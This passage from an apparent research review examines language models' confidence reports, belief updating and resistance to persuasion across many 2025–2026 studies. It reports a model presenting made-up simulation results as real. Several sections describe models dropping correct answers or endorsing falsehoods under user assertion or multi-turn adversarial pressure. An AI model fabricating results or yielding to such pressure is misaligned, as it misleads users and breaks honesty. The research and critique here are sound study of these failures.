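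In these tests, the researchers varied the instruction to answer (for example, "Answer the question with minimal words") but not the question itself. In a second test of stated confidence, they varied the request for confidence instead. Seven versions asked for a number on different scales, replaced "probability" with "certainty" or "confidence", or offered 13 phrases from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost certain". Average robustness was 0.986 when they varied the instruction to answer (an average standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points) and 0.913 when they varied the request for confidence (8.7 percentage points).

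The first figure is less impressive than it looks. As Xia and colleagues point out, most answers stayed the same, so the model received almost identical text when they asked for its confidence. The measure also excludes wordings that changed the answer, which made up 12% to 36% of the prompts, depending on the question set.

The second figure somewhat overstates the problem. The researchers counted "Almost certain", the top phrase, as 95%, so a model that answered "100%" to the five numerical requests and chose that phrase for the other two would have a standard deviation of 2.3 points even if its confidence stayed the same. That could account for about a quarter of the 8.7. Larger models were more consistent across requests than smaller ones.

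An average can still hide very large changes. On the question about Ti, the Mistral model gave equivalent answers to all ten versions of the instruction, but its stated confidence was 100% for five versions and 0% for the other five.

### Numbers, labels and bets

The confidence score a model reports seems to be rather coarse. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that six models' three most common numbers made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of their responses on a scale from 0 to 100. A scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones better.

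Asking for confidence in a different format has a larger effect. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three ways for a model to express confidence: a number from 0 to 100, a choice of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a decision to answer or pass, where a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −2 and a pass 0. The correlations were 0.126 between number and label, −0.069 between number and decision, and 0.247 between label and decision. If the model had a stable confidence and reported it faithfully, the correlations should have been much higher.

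These correlations are low partly because the numbers hardly varied, with 13,121 of 15,000 responses at 90 or higher. But this lack of variation doesn't explain the model's decisions to answer or pass. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering is worth *p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2 points on average, which is better than passing whenever *p* is above two thirds. A model that really was at least 90% confident should never pass, yet this one passed 26.8% of the time after reporting 90 or higher.

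Some formats may also confuse the model. In a brief test, Pawitan and Holmes asked GPT-4o for fair betting odds on its answers, and it offered even odds 81% of the time. Even odds imply 50% confidence, but the model kept 96% of these answers when they asked it to reconsider. They suspect that it misunderstood the odds. If so, the odds were a poor measure of its confidence.

### Whether confidence does anything

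Pawitan and Holmes concluded that the models of the time had no "internally coherent sense of confidence". On a test of logical fallacies, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo gave every answer a confidence of 100, though only about two thirds of the answers were right. On questions about causation, Mistral Large 2 kept 13% of its answers after the prompt "Please think again carefully". It kept 98% when the researchers first asked for its confidence and then explained that they always ask for a double-check.

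This is good evidence of overconfidence, but it doesn't support the conclusion about coherence. As the researchers acknowledge, an unexplained request to think again suggests that the answer was wrong, so a model that changes its answer may be responding to that hint. A model could also have a coherent sense of confidence but report it badly. Finding out would require looking inside the model for a sense of confidence that affects its behavior.

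Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers, first without any way to decline and then with the option to abstain. GPT-4o's confidence, measured from its word probabilities in the first round, predicted its abstentions in the second round much better than question difficulty did. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

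That figure is a decision threshold, the degree of belief at which a model becomes more likely than not to accept a claim or act on it. Although it resembles a standard for how much confidence is enough, it was obtained with a prompt that included a warning about questions with no correct answer and the phrase "better to be safe than sorry". A prompt that encouraged more risk might well have produced a lower threshold.

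To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They averaged this activity over 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining, and subtracted the average over 25 on which the preference was weak. They then added or subtracted this difference as the model processed new questions. Without intervention, Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time. The strongest shift towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest shift towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

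This shows that the internal activity affects behaviour, but it's less clear that the activity is confidence. The researchers built the intervention from a contrast between answering and abstaining, so it may partly reflect a willingness to answer. They attribute about 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real answers, but "confidence in abstaining" is just the probability of choosing to abstain, which is very close to the behaviour they wanted to explain. The first-round measurements avoid this problem because the model could not abstain in that round. They are only correlational, but the two results together make a fairly strong case.

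They also told the models to answer only when their confidence exceeded a given threshold. The models abstained more often at higher thresholds, as they should, but GPT-4o was very cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained about half the time even if the threshold was only 46%.

Gemma barely followed this rule with the wording that worked for GPT-4o. It abstained less than 5% of the time until the required confidence reached 80%, and only 34.4% of the time above that. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%, and the researchers used the paraphrase that raised this abstention rate to 100%. Choosing a prompt that works is reasonable in a study of how a model uses its confidence, but the need to choose one shows how much wording can matter at this stage.

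### Reports of an internal state

Stated confidence and word probability were only weakly related in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4. Yet in all four models, each helped to predict abstention even after controlling for the other. A probe of Gemma's activity just before it answered accounted for 58% of the variance in confidence based on word probabilities and 39% of the variance in stated confidence. The researchers conclude that the two measures each reflect only part of a richer internal state. The 39% is the more interesting figure because the model stated its confidence later, in response to a separate prompt, whereas it computes its word probabilities directly from this activity.

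*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines whether a model computes its confidence while answering or only when asked for it. According to a summary in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), the evidence suggests that the model computes its confidence as it answers, stores it near the answer and retrieves it when asked. If so, the model might retrieve the same stored information in response to different requests but turn it into different numbers.

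In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a network that inflate its stated confidence. They took questions that two small models, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, had answered wrongly, put the correct answer into the transcript as if the model had given it, and asked for its confidence again. They then selected cases in which the model had been confident in its wrong answer and became much less confident when the correct one replaced it. They traced the difference to a circuit, a small set of connected components, mostly in the middle and late layers. Removing the circuit's connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the models' preference for high confidence numbers over low ones.

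In a further test on Qwen, replacing the model's answer with a different wrong answer of the same type lowered its confidence nearly as much as replacing it with the correct answer did, and implicated the same ten leading components. The circuit apparently raises confidence in whatever the model itself has said, which would explain why a correct answer can lower confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tests for a similar bias by comparing a model's confidence in its own answer with its confidence in an answer that the user supplies. Zhao and colleagues also found a different circuit in cases where the correct answer raised Qwen's confidence, and it shared none of the ten components.

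They also repeated the search on Qwen with three other prompts asking for its confidence. The middle column shows how far replacing the answer shifted the model's scores from high numbers towards low ones.

| Request | Shift | Leading components shared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 7.07 | 10 of 10 |
| "How certain are you that it is correct?" | 10.63 | 8 of 10 |
| "On a scale from 0 to 100, how sure are you?" | 3.75 | 7 of 10 |
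| "How likely is it that your answer is accurate?" | 3.35 | 6 of 10 |

Most of the components were the same across wordings, but the effect was about three times as large for one wording as for another. This fits the idea that the model draws on a common source for different requests but reports it differently. However, the evidence comes from one small model and one set of questions, and four of the ten components differed, which is not trivial.

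The researchers reduced Qwen's calibration error on PopQA from 0.492 to 0.111 by weakening the circuit's influence while the model was reporting its confidence. The model had already answered by then, so its stated confidence can change a great deal while the answer stays fixed. The lower error doesn't necessarily mean that the model got better at telling which answers were right, because a model that gave every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, would have an error of 0.

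### Could the measurements all be wrong?

Keeling and Street argue that statements about a model's confidence could be generally false even if models have credences, because the three methods may all fail to track them. They take credences to be real mental states that, together with desires, cause behaviour. In 2024 they thought it plausible that models have such states but considered the evidence inconclusive.

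One objection to asking a model for its confidence is that its answer is randomly sampled. The model might output "95%" once and "90%" the next time, so a single answer is not a reliable measure of its credence.

Counting many answers reduces this problem but introduces another, because the result depends on settings that the user chooses. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely answer come up more often, and top-p, which limits sampling to the most likely words, can make the answers almost unanimous. A credence stored in the weights can't depend on either setting. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1 and no limit on sampling, which preserves the probabilities the model learned in training. Even then, they say, we have no account of why the spread of answers should reflect a credence.

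Word probabilities raise a different difficulty, since they belong to words and credences belong to propositions. Suppose a model, asked whether Steve's GPS unit is an accessory, gives "yes" a probability of 0.50, "sure" 0.06, "no" 0.14, "probably" 0.20 and irrelevant words 0.10. Its credence might be 0.50, the probability of "yes". But "sure" means the same thing here, which brings the total to 0.56. Some of the remaining probability belongs to irrelevant words, so perhaps we should count only the words that affirm or deny:

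$$\frac{0.50 + 0.06}{0.50 + 0.06 + 0.14} = 0.80$$

This ignores "probably", which also expresses a view about the GPS unit. It isn't clear how to combine a 50% chance of saying "yes" with a 20% chance of saying "probably". Whichever formula we choose, rewording the question may change the result.

The point about random draws is the weakest part of the argument. A reading from a thermometer with some random error is still evidence of the temperature, and averaging several readings gives better evidence. The demand for an account of the link is more serious, and the newer experiments partly meet it. Kumaran and colleagues found an internal state that affects whether a model answers and that partly predicts both its word probabilities and its stated confidence. That is roughly the causal role that Keeling and Street require of a credence, so the case for model credences is stronger than it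 was in 2024. It still isn't conclusive, because the experiment covered only multiple-choice questions and the decision to abstain, whereas a credence should also affect what else the model infers and does.

The same results support their doubts about measurement. If stated confidence and word probability correlate at only 0.3 to 0.4, at least one of them is a poor measure of any single credence. The results also seem to weaken the case for the proposed temperature of 1. Kumaran and colleagues had to recalculate GPT-4o's word probabilities at a temperature of 4.1 to match them to its accuracy. With only two options, that would turn a 99% probability into about 75%. The recalculated probabilities also predicted abstention better than the originals.

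The difficulty with words and propositions matters most for formulas that turn a single output into a credence. We can instead treat each output as imperfect evidence and ask how well it predicts the others. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, compared models' reported probabilities with their decisions in simplified medical diagnosis tasks. The reports didn't capture everything the decisions revealed, but the discrepancies were small for the strongest models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that stated probabilities are relatively good measures of a latent belief, a single number that researchers infer from many of a model's responses.

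Rewording remains the hardest problem, because Kumaran and colleagues didn't test whether the internal state stays the same when the question changes form. Xia and colleagues came closer to testing this, since two of their probes read internal activity under ten versions of the instruction. The probe at the end of the answer was less robust than stated confidence and was easily misled by surface details. When Llama 3.3 70B answered a question about lenses, the probe's confidence was 0.07 for "Concave lens" and 1.00 for "Concave". This makes it hard to tell whether the model's confidence had changed or the probe measured it poorly.

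A better test would reword the question and measure the model's internal confidence before it starts its answer. If that measurement stayed the same while the stated confidence changed, the wording would be affecting only what the model reports. If both changed together, the wording would also be affecting how strongly the model believes the claim, and even a model with a fixed threshold for accepting claims would accept a claim in one wording and reject it in another.

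## Changes in how evidence is weighed and conclusions are checked

Researchers can't tell whether a model's standards depend on the context by recording only its answers. They have to look at how it weighs evidence and how much it checks before settling on an answer. For example, a claims adjuster who reverses a decision after seeing a new receipt may still be applying the same standard. An adjuster who stops reading receipts has changed standards, even if they happen to approve the same claims as before.

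### When a model stops checking

Models that reason before they answer often double-check a solution after finding it. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) tested whether irrelevant text affects this checking. They gave five models olympiad mathematics problems and hard science questions, both alone and in three contexts. In the first, a long extract from Shakespeare's plays came before the problem. In the second, the model had solved an unrelated problem earlier in the conversation. In the third, one message contained two problems.

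The table shows the effect of the plays on the mathematics problems. Length is the average number of tokens of reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, after the plays | Length, alone | Length, after the plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
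| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

The largest reduction was on the science questions, where Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning shrank by 74% when it had already solved another problem in the conversation. Its accuracy only fell from 89.6% to 88.7%, so the change would be hard to notice from the answers alone. The one exception to the general pattern was Kimi K2, which reasoned slightly longer about mathematics in the second turn of a conversation. The results for two problems in one message are weaker evidence, because it may be sensible for a model to divide its effort between them, whereas a few scenes of Shakespeare give it no reason to think less carefully about a mathematics problem.

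Most of the lost reasoning was checking. On easier problems, the plays shortened Qwen3 32B's reasoning before its first candidate answer by 12.4% and its reasoning after that answer by 36.1%. The plays didn't seem to confuse the model. Its reasoning mentioned them briefly, if at all, and treated them as irrelevant.

Rodionov and colleagues wanted to rule out the possibility that the model checked less because its reasoning had taken a different course and contained less to doubt. They removed the last 64 tokens from reasoning the model had already written, then had it write 64 new ones with different amounts of irrelevant text before the problem. The reasoning before the new tokens was therefore identical.

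| Irrelevant text before the problem | Reasoning ended | New text included "wait" | New text included "but" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 11% | 46% |
| 128 tokens | 26% | 10% | 38% |
| 16,000 tokens | 46% | 5% | 20% |

They also asked the model how confident it was in these partial solutions. Of the solutions it had written after the plays, it gave its highest confidence score to 41.2% when no irrelevant text came before them and to 85.4% when 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text did.

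This is some of the most direct evidence that a reasoning standard can vary with context. The problem and the work so far were the same, but the model was more than twice as likely to treat the work as finished. The irrelevant text may have lowered the model's threshold for stopping, or it may have left the threshold unchanged and inflated the model's confidence, which would fit the confidence scores. Even in the second case, the standard as a whole would not be stable, because the model would be judging the same reasoning differently for no good reason.

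The irrelevant text made Gemma worse at finding mistakes as well as less likely to check its reasoning. When the researchers added the sentence "Wait, let's check everything again" to Gemma's reasoning, its accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the plays still in the prompt and to 71.8% with them removed.

Prompting for maximum effort didn't solve the problem either. It made gpt-oss-120b reason about 14% longer with or without the plays, so adding the plays still cut the length of its reasoning in half. Further training on examples with irrelevant text almost eliminated the shortening in Olmo 3 7B, a small open model, but its accuracy still fell from 96.1% to 93.8% when such text was present. The experiments don't show what happens inside the models, and Rodionov and colleagues acknowledge that their added contexts are artificial.

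### A rule for changing one's mind

Bayes' rule, which a model would be following if it inferred its task from examples, also specifies exactly how far evidence should change a credence. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The rule multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the accident broke Steve's GPS unit and that otherwise it was already broken. A mechanic then finds a crack that is four times as likely if the accident broke the unit as if it was already broken. The odds that the accident broke it rise from 1 to 4, so the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

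A model could get this wrong consistently. If it always starts with too high or too low a probability of earlier damage, its conclusions will be off even if it handles the evidence correctly. For example, with a starting probability of 0.7, the same crack would raise the probability to 0.90. The model might also always give evidence too little weight. We can represent this by raising the likelihood ratio to a power *w*, where *w* = 1 gives Bayes' rule. If *w* is 0.5, the crack only doubles the odds, and the probability rises to 0.67.

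A model that uses the same *w* in every context has a standard, even if it is a poor one. But if the model reaches 0.8 when the mechanic's report comes first in the file and 0.67 when the report comes last, no single *w* describes its behavior. Only the second pattern supports the challenge from prompt sensitivity.

### Supporting, conflicting and irrelevant evidence

*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested some simple consequences of the rule on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old. Supporting evidence should raise confidence in a claim, conflicting evidence should lower it, and irrelevant evidence should leave it unchanged. The researchers asked the models questions with and without a passage of evidence. The table shows the models' average stated confidence in their answers to trivia questions.

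| Evidence | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 91.5% |
| Supporting | 92.2% | 93.3% |
| Supporting, with some sentences also contradicted | 92.5% | 92.6% |
| Conflicting | 79.7% | 86.6% |
| Irrelevant (from another question) | 69.0% | 87.8% |

Supporting evidence raised confidence, as it should. The contradictions had little effect, which is reasonable if the models could identify the false sentences. Irrelevant passages lowered confidence, by nearly 14 points in GPT-3.5, which breaks the rule. When the passages came from a completely different kind of question, confidence was closer to its level without evidence. The models may have treated a passage on a related topic as likely to help and lowered their confidence when it didn't.

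The results for conflicting evidence are hard to interpret because the models reported confidence in their current answer, which the evidence could change. On school mathematics problems, conflicting evidence raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 74.0% to 93.1%, while only 2.3% of its answers were right. It had apparently adopted the faulty solutions in the prompt. Bayes' rule allows confidence to rise in an answer that the evidence supports, so the model may have given the faulty solutions too much weight rather than failed to update. A cleaner test would fix one claim in advance and ask for its probability before and after the evidence.

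Irrelevant text had the opposite effect on Qwen3, which became more confident in its partial solutions when text from a Shakespeare play came before the question. The two results come from different models and tasks, and the irrelevant text was offered as evidence in one case but only preceded the question in the other. Together, they still count against the idea that irrelevant text biases all models in one direction.

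### Fixed biases and changing rules

Some departures from Bayes' rule look like fixed biases. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) reports that when models estimated how often a coin lands heads, their errors came mostly from poor priors, the probabilities they assigned before seeing any flips. They then updated roughly as they should. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models overreacted to new data, meaning a *w* above 1. This overreaction may not be entirely fixed, since their beliefs moved most after the first results and later updates were better judged.

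Other results suggest that the rule varies with the context. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) tracked the beliefs of Llama 3.1 70B, as read from its internal activity, through repeated games. The model's updates were about the right size in early rounds but too small later on. Bayes' rule already accounts for earlier observations, so the length of a game does not justify giving new ones less weight than the rule does. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that two models came close to the Bayesian answer in a scenario about gender and whether someone is a doctor or a nurse. But the models reported substantially different probabilities when the researchers asked for their judgments in a different order.

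Models weigh evidence much more accurately when they can reason before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented classes of protein and told models how likely each experimental result was for each class. The models had to work out the probability of every class as the results came in. Without written reasoning, all five models were far from the correct probabilities after a few experiments. Three of the models could also reason at length, and when they did, their answers were almost exact. Their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes.

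I wouldn't count this as a change of standard. A person who has to multiply eight fractions instantly will also get the wrong answer, whatever rule they accept. In a harder version that required numerical simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the right method but couldn't run it, and reported made-up results. When it could write and run code, it came close to the correct probabilities. The made-up results are a more serious fault than bad arithmetic, because the model treated a calculation it had never done as evidence.

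Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models' probabilities for future events were consistent with one another. If a model gives one team a 60% chance of winning a match and its opponent 50%, and a draw is impossible, someone could sell it a bet on each side for a total of $1.10. Exactly one bet will pay out $1, so the model is certain to lose 10 cents. The researchers could usually construct bets that guaranteed a loss in more than half of the scenarios when they asked about related events in separate conversations. The share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B when they asked about the events in a single conversation.

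So these models can apply the rules of probability when they can see their earlier answers. The failures across conversations may be less serious than they sound, because even a one-percentage-point discrepancy guarantees a loss, and random sampling alone could produce a discrepancy that small. Still, the probabilities a model gives in different conversations may not be consistent with one another.

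Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, tested whether models update in line with their own probability estimates. According to Filbry and colleagues, the method compares a model's updated probabilities with those implied by its prior and its estimates of how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis. Chen and colleagues had models take evidence into account in several ways. Some led to nearly Bayesian updates, but with others the models seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb. The rule a model follows therefore depends partly on how it is made to process the evidence.

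More surprisingly, the rules of thumb often led to better performance. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' stated probabilities describe the world poorly. Suppose a model's stated probabilities imply that the crack is four times as likely if the accident was to blame, but the true figure is two. Applying Bayes' rule to the model's numbers gives 0.8, whereas a rule of thumb that discounts the evidence might give the correct answer, 0.67. A departure from Bayes' rule is still an inconsistency, but it doesn't show that the model weighs evidence badly, because its judgment may be good even when its stated probabilities describe that judgment poorly.

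Larger models seem to follow Bayes' theorem more closely when they update their beliefs. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found a correlation of 0.906 between how closely models' updates followed the theorem and the logarithm of their number of parameters.

### When to take someone's word

A user's claim can also be evidence. Its strength depends on how much more likely the user is to make the claim if it is true than if it is false. Suppose a model is 90% confident in its answer to a multiple-choice question and gives one rival answer the other 10%. A user then says the rival is right. If users are four times as likely to say this when it is true as when it is false, the odds of the rival rise from 1/9 to 4/9, and its probability from 0.10 to 0.31. The model should become less confident but keep its answer. If the user is an expert who is 20 times as likely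 to say this when it is true, the probability of the rival rises to 0.69 and the model should switch.

If the user repeats the claim, the odds should barely change, since someone who believes it will probably repeat it whether or not it's true. A model that treated the repetition as independent evidence would multiply the odds by four again, to 16/9, and give in to an ordinary user who had only insisted. Threats and appeals to friendship should usually have no effect.

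A model's confidence matters too. If it had been only 60% confident in its first answer, with the other 40% on the rival, the ordinary user's word would have been enough to change its answer. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* similarly proposes that a model may be generally deferential or stubborn, but on average it shouldn't defer more often when its confidence is high than when it is low. By this standard, counting how often a model gives way isn't enough to judge whether it was right to do so.

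*AfriSyCo* (Awuni, Gyening and Owusu, 2026) separated the effect of asserting an answer from the effect of mentioning it. Seven open models with 8 to 12 billion weights answered multiple-choice questions in six African languages, and the study kept the 1,415 cases where the first answer was right. A follow-up message in English then named a wrong option, either as a possibility ("Candidate answer") or as a fact ("Correct answer"). Some messages also told the model to verify the question independently. The table shows how often the models chose the wrong option, averaged over three sets of wordings.

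| The message presents the wrong option as | No request to verify | Request to verify |
|---|---|---|
| A possible answer | 54.1% | 26.8% |
| The correct answer | 74.7% | 67.0% |

Even without an assertion or a request to verify, the models abandoned a right answer for the named option more than half the time. Asserting that the option was correct raised that rate by about 20 percentage points without a request to verify and by about 40 with one. The difference isn't just a ceiling effect, in which an already high percentage has little room to rise, because the assertion also multiplied the odds of choosing the wrong option by about 2.5 without the request and about 5.5 with it.

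These odds describe choices over many trials, not a model's degree of belief. But they suggest that the weight given to a user's word depended on an instruction that gave no information about the user's reliability. If anything, we would expect a model told to check for itself to rely less on a bare assertion.

The exact wording also mattered. The assertion added 42.5 points on average when phrased as "Correct answer:" followed by the option, and 20.1 when phrased as an instruction to treat the option as correct. The first looks like an answer key, so deferring to it may be reasonable. That justification is less convincing for Qwen3 8B in Twi, a language spoken in Ghana. Across 48 cases, paraphrasing a follow-up message written in Twi reduced how often the model chose the wrong option from 70.8% to 4.2%.

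Guessing doesn't explain the assertion's effect. These models are small and many of them know the test languages poorly, so some of their right answers may have been lucky guesses, and a model that is guessing should readily take someone's word. Awuni and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 611 cases in which the model was still right after they reordered the options. The assertion had a slightly larger effect in those cases (34.8 points, compared with 30.4 overall).

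### Pressure over a long conversation

*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) tests models on five claims from different domains that should survive almost any amount of argument from a stranger. A user asserted the opposite of each claim: that the Earth is flat, that the Apollo landing was fake, that evolution is false, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 5. The user then challenged the model's objections without offering any evidence about the claim itself, following a branching plan that the researchers call an adversarial dialogue tree. Some challenges questioned whether a system trained on text can know anything. Others appealed to trust and partnership, exploited the model's earlier concessions, or criticised the way it argued.

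All eight models from the first round, in October 2025, gave way, typically within three to eight turns. The reported results for eight newer models, tested in February 2026, seem to conflict. In a March supplement, Sokol and colleagues reported that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted in all five domains, with GPT-5.2 giving way in none of 65 turns. In the latest version of the paper, from October, they report that every model eventually gave way.

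This seems to be because the researchers kept making the test harder. Sixty-five turns over five claims is 13 turns per claim, while the conversations in the latest version have 20. When some of the newer models held out against the sceptical arguments, the researchers described the models' argumentative habits back to them, for example that they always concede a point and then find a graceful way to stop. The remaining models then gave way. The latest version also counts a failure if a model gives way in any one of five runs. The newer models therefore resisted challenges that had defeated the older ones, but not every challenge.

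A model that "gives way" could either endorse the false claim or suspend judgment about the true one. Sokol and colleagues don't report how often each happened. They also didn't put people through the same conversations, and people might suspend judgment too, as many philosophy students have probably done about the external world during a seminar.

Sokol and colleagues argue that a thinker with core beliefs would say something like "I can't answer your argument, but the Earth is still round". This would be reasonable, since none of us can check our senses without relying on them, yet we still trust what we know about geography. None of the models replied this way at the point where they conceded. The researchers conclude that the models' resistance depended on the quality of the argument, and that the models held on to a claim only as long as they had a rebuttal.

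If that is right, the newer models were following a rule of withdrawing any claim they couldn't defend. The rule is bad because a persistent sophist can exploit it, but a model that applied it in all five domains would have a fairly stable standard. The study is therefore better evidence that models lack core beliefs than that they lack stable reasoning standards.

However, the models don't seem to have applied the rule evenly. An argument that a model can't verify anything it learned in training applies to every claim, including whatever the user says next, so a model that accepted it should have suspended judgment about all of them. It had no reason to declare the Earth flat, as DeepSeek Reasoner did when the user made it choose between trusting the user and trusting its training texts.

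DeepSeek may only have been playing along. The prompts discouraged pretence, but Sokol and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule it out, and one conversation with Gemini 3 Pro suggests that it happens. Gemini said that evolution was false, then retracted this at the user's next demand, explaining that it had been trying to work within the user's framework. This resembles the historical role-play that Sturgeon and colleagues studied, in which a model's assertions changed much more than its internal signs of belief.

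In the March supplement, the researchers also gave GPT-5.2 a "friendly" personality and argued with it about the Moon landing. It eventually withdrew its claim that the landing happened and, if forced to give a number, put the probability at 50%. Sokol and colleagues infer that its usual firmness is a rhetorical habit rather than part of a stable worldview. A friendly manner is no reason to doubt the Moon landing. But the test covered one model and one topic, and it isn't clear that GPT-5.2 had faced the same arguments without the persona. It later gave way without the persona too, so the extra pressure may have mattered more than the friendliness.

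Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, made a more controlled comparison with six older models. They varied the system instructions but kept the same types of persuasive appeal, such as repetition and emotional pleas, for up to four turns. GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting persuasion on general factual questions fell from 84.0% to 64.5% when its instructions described it as having low self-esteem. Llama 3.3 70B's score fell by less than 4 points, from 45.3%. An instruction to have low self-esteem is arguably an instruction to give in more easily, so GPT-4o-mini may have been playing the role it was given. Huang and colleagues also found that asking models to state their confidence made them give in sooner. That is harder to justify, because asking for a confidence score neither tells a model to be more compliant nor provides evidence for the user's claim.

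## Evidence of a stable belief beneath varying responses

Most of the experiments so far changed one feature of a prompt and recorded the effect on the output. Another approach is to collect many kinds of answers about the same case and look for one belief that would explain them all. For example, an adjuster might call a claim "probably valid", put the chance that it is valid at 70%, and approve it. A single degree of belief could explain all three answers.

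In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, the economist Alex Smolin and the computer scientist Bryan Wilder infer a latent belief between 0 and 1 from some of a model's answers about a case, then use it to predict the rest. The idea comes from interpretationism, the view that a system has the beliefs and desires that best predict its behaviour if we assume it is rational.

### One number behind sixteen answers

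They tested nine models, ranging from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a short profile of a patient and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which villagers try to work out which players are secretly killing them, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

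Each case came with 16 prompts, all of which asked the model to reason before answering. Three asked how likely the event was, one as a number, one on a five-point scale and one as a choice between five ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision. One of these didn't specify how much evidence to require and asked only, for example, whether to screen the patient. The other 12 did specify this, in three framings with four levels each. The table shows the versions that correspond to a threshold of 20%.

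| Framing | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Probability | Screen if the probability of disease is at least 20% |
| Costs | Missing a sick patient costs 4 times as much as screening a healthy one |
| Bet | Gain 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |

These instructions are equivalent for anyone who wants the best average result. If the probability of disease is *z*, the bet is worth 4*z* − (1 − *z*) = 5*z* − 1 points on average, which is positive when *z* is above 20%. The average loss is 4*z* without screening and 1 − *z* with it, so the cut-off is again 20%. Replacing 4 with 19, 9 or 2 gives cut-offs of 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

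Smolin and Wilder assume that the latent belief *z* sets the chance of each decision as follows, where *a* = 1 means that the model acts:

$$\text{logit}\,P(a = 1) = \alpha + \beta\,\text{logit}(z), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

They require *β* to be positive, so a stronger belief always makes action more likely. At the decision threshold, the left side is 0, so logit(*z*) equals −*α*/*β*. To put *z* on a probability scale, they assume that the probability a model reports equals *z* on average, with random scatter.

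Suppose a model's latent belief that a patient has the disease is 0.25 (a logit of −1.10). If *α* is 13.86 and *β* is 10 for the 20% prompt, then −*α*/*β* is −1.386, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.20, and the model screens the patient with probability 0.95. If *α* is 6.93 for the 33.3% prompt and *β* is still 10, the threshold is 0.33 and the probability of screening falls to 0.02. The change in instruction reverses the decision without any change in the belief.

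The value of *β* determines how sharply the model's behaviour changes at the threshold. With the same two thresholds and a *β* of 1, the probabilities would be 0.57 and 0.40, and the model would barely seem to follow a rule.

### How well the number predicts

The researchers fitted the formula on about four fifths of the cases and tested it on the rest. They inferred *z* from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. Their main score, the concordance index, measures how often the prediction correctly ranks two cases that received different responses to a prompt. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

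The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variance in their responses. Weak models scored much lower. Adding a second latent number or using a more flexible curve than the formula above made almost no difference.

This test allows each prompt to have its own threshold, so a model that always demanded more evidence for bets than for other decisions could still get a perfect score. A harder test used a single *α* and *β* for every framing, together with the threshold *τ* stated or implied in the prompt:

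$$\text{logit}\,P(a = 1) = \alpha + \beta\,[\text{logit}(z) - \text{logit}(\tau)]$$

They fitted this version on two framings and tested its predictions of decisions in the third, and did the same with the three domains. Predictions for the most capable models stayed accurate, explaining roughly 60% to 80% of the variance even when both the framing and the domain were new. Predictions for weaker models were much worse than in the first test.

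For the best models, the reported probability alone recovered over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers together. For example, if the other answers together gave a concordance of 0.90 and the reported probability gave 0.87, with chance at 0.50, the reported probability would recover 0.37/0.40, or about 93%.

This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that a model's confidence score barely correlated with its decisions to answer or pass. But those scores hardly varied, whereas the questions about patients and werewolves have a wider range of reasonable answers. These questions also concern an outside event rather than the model's own reliability.

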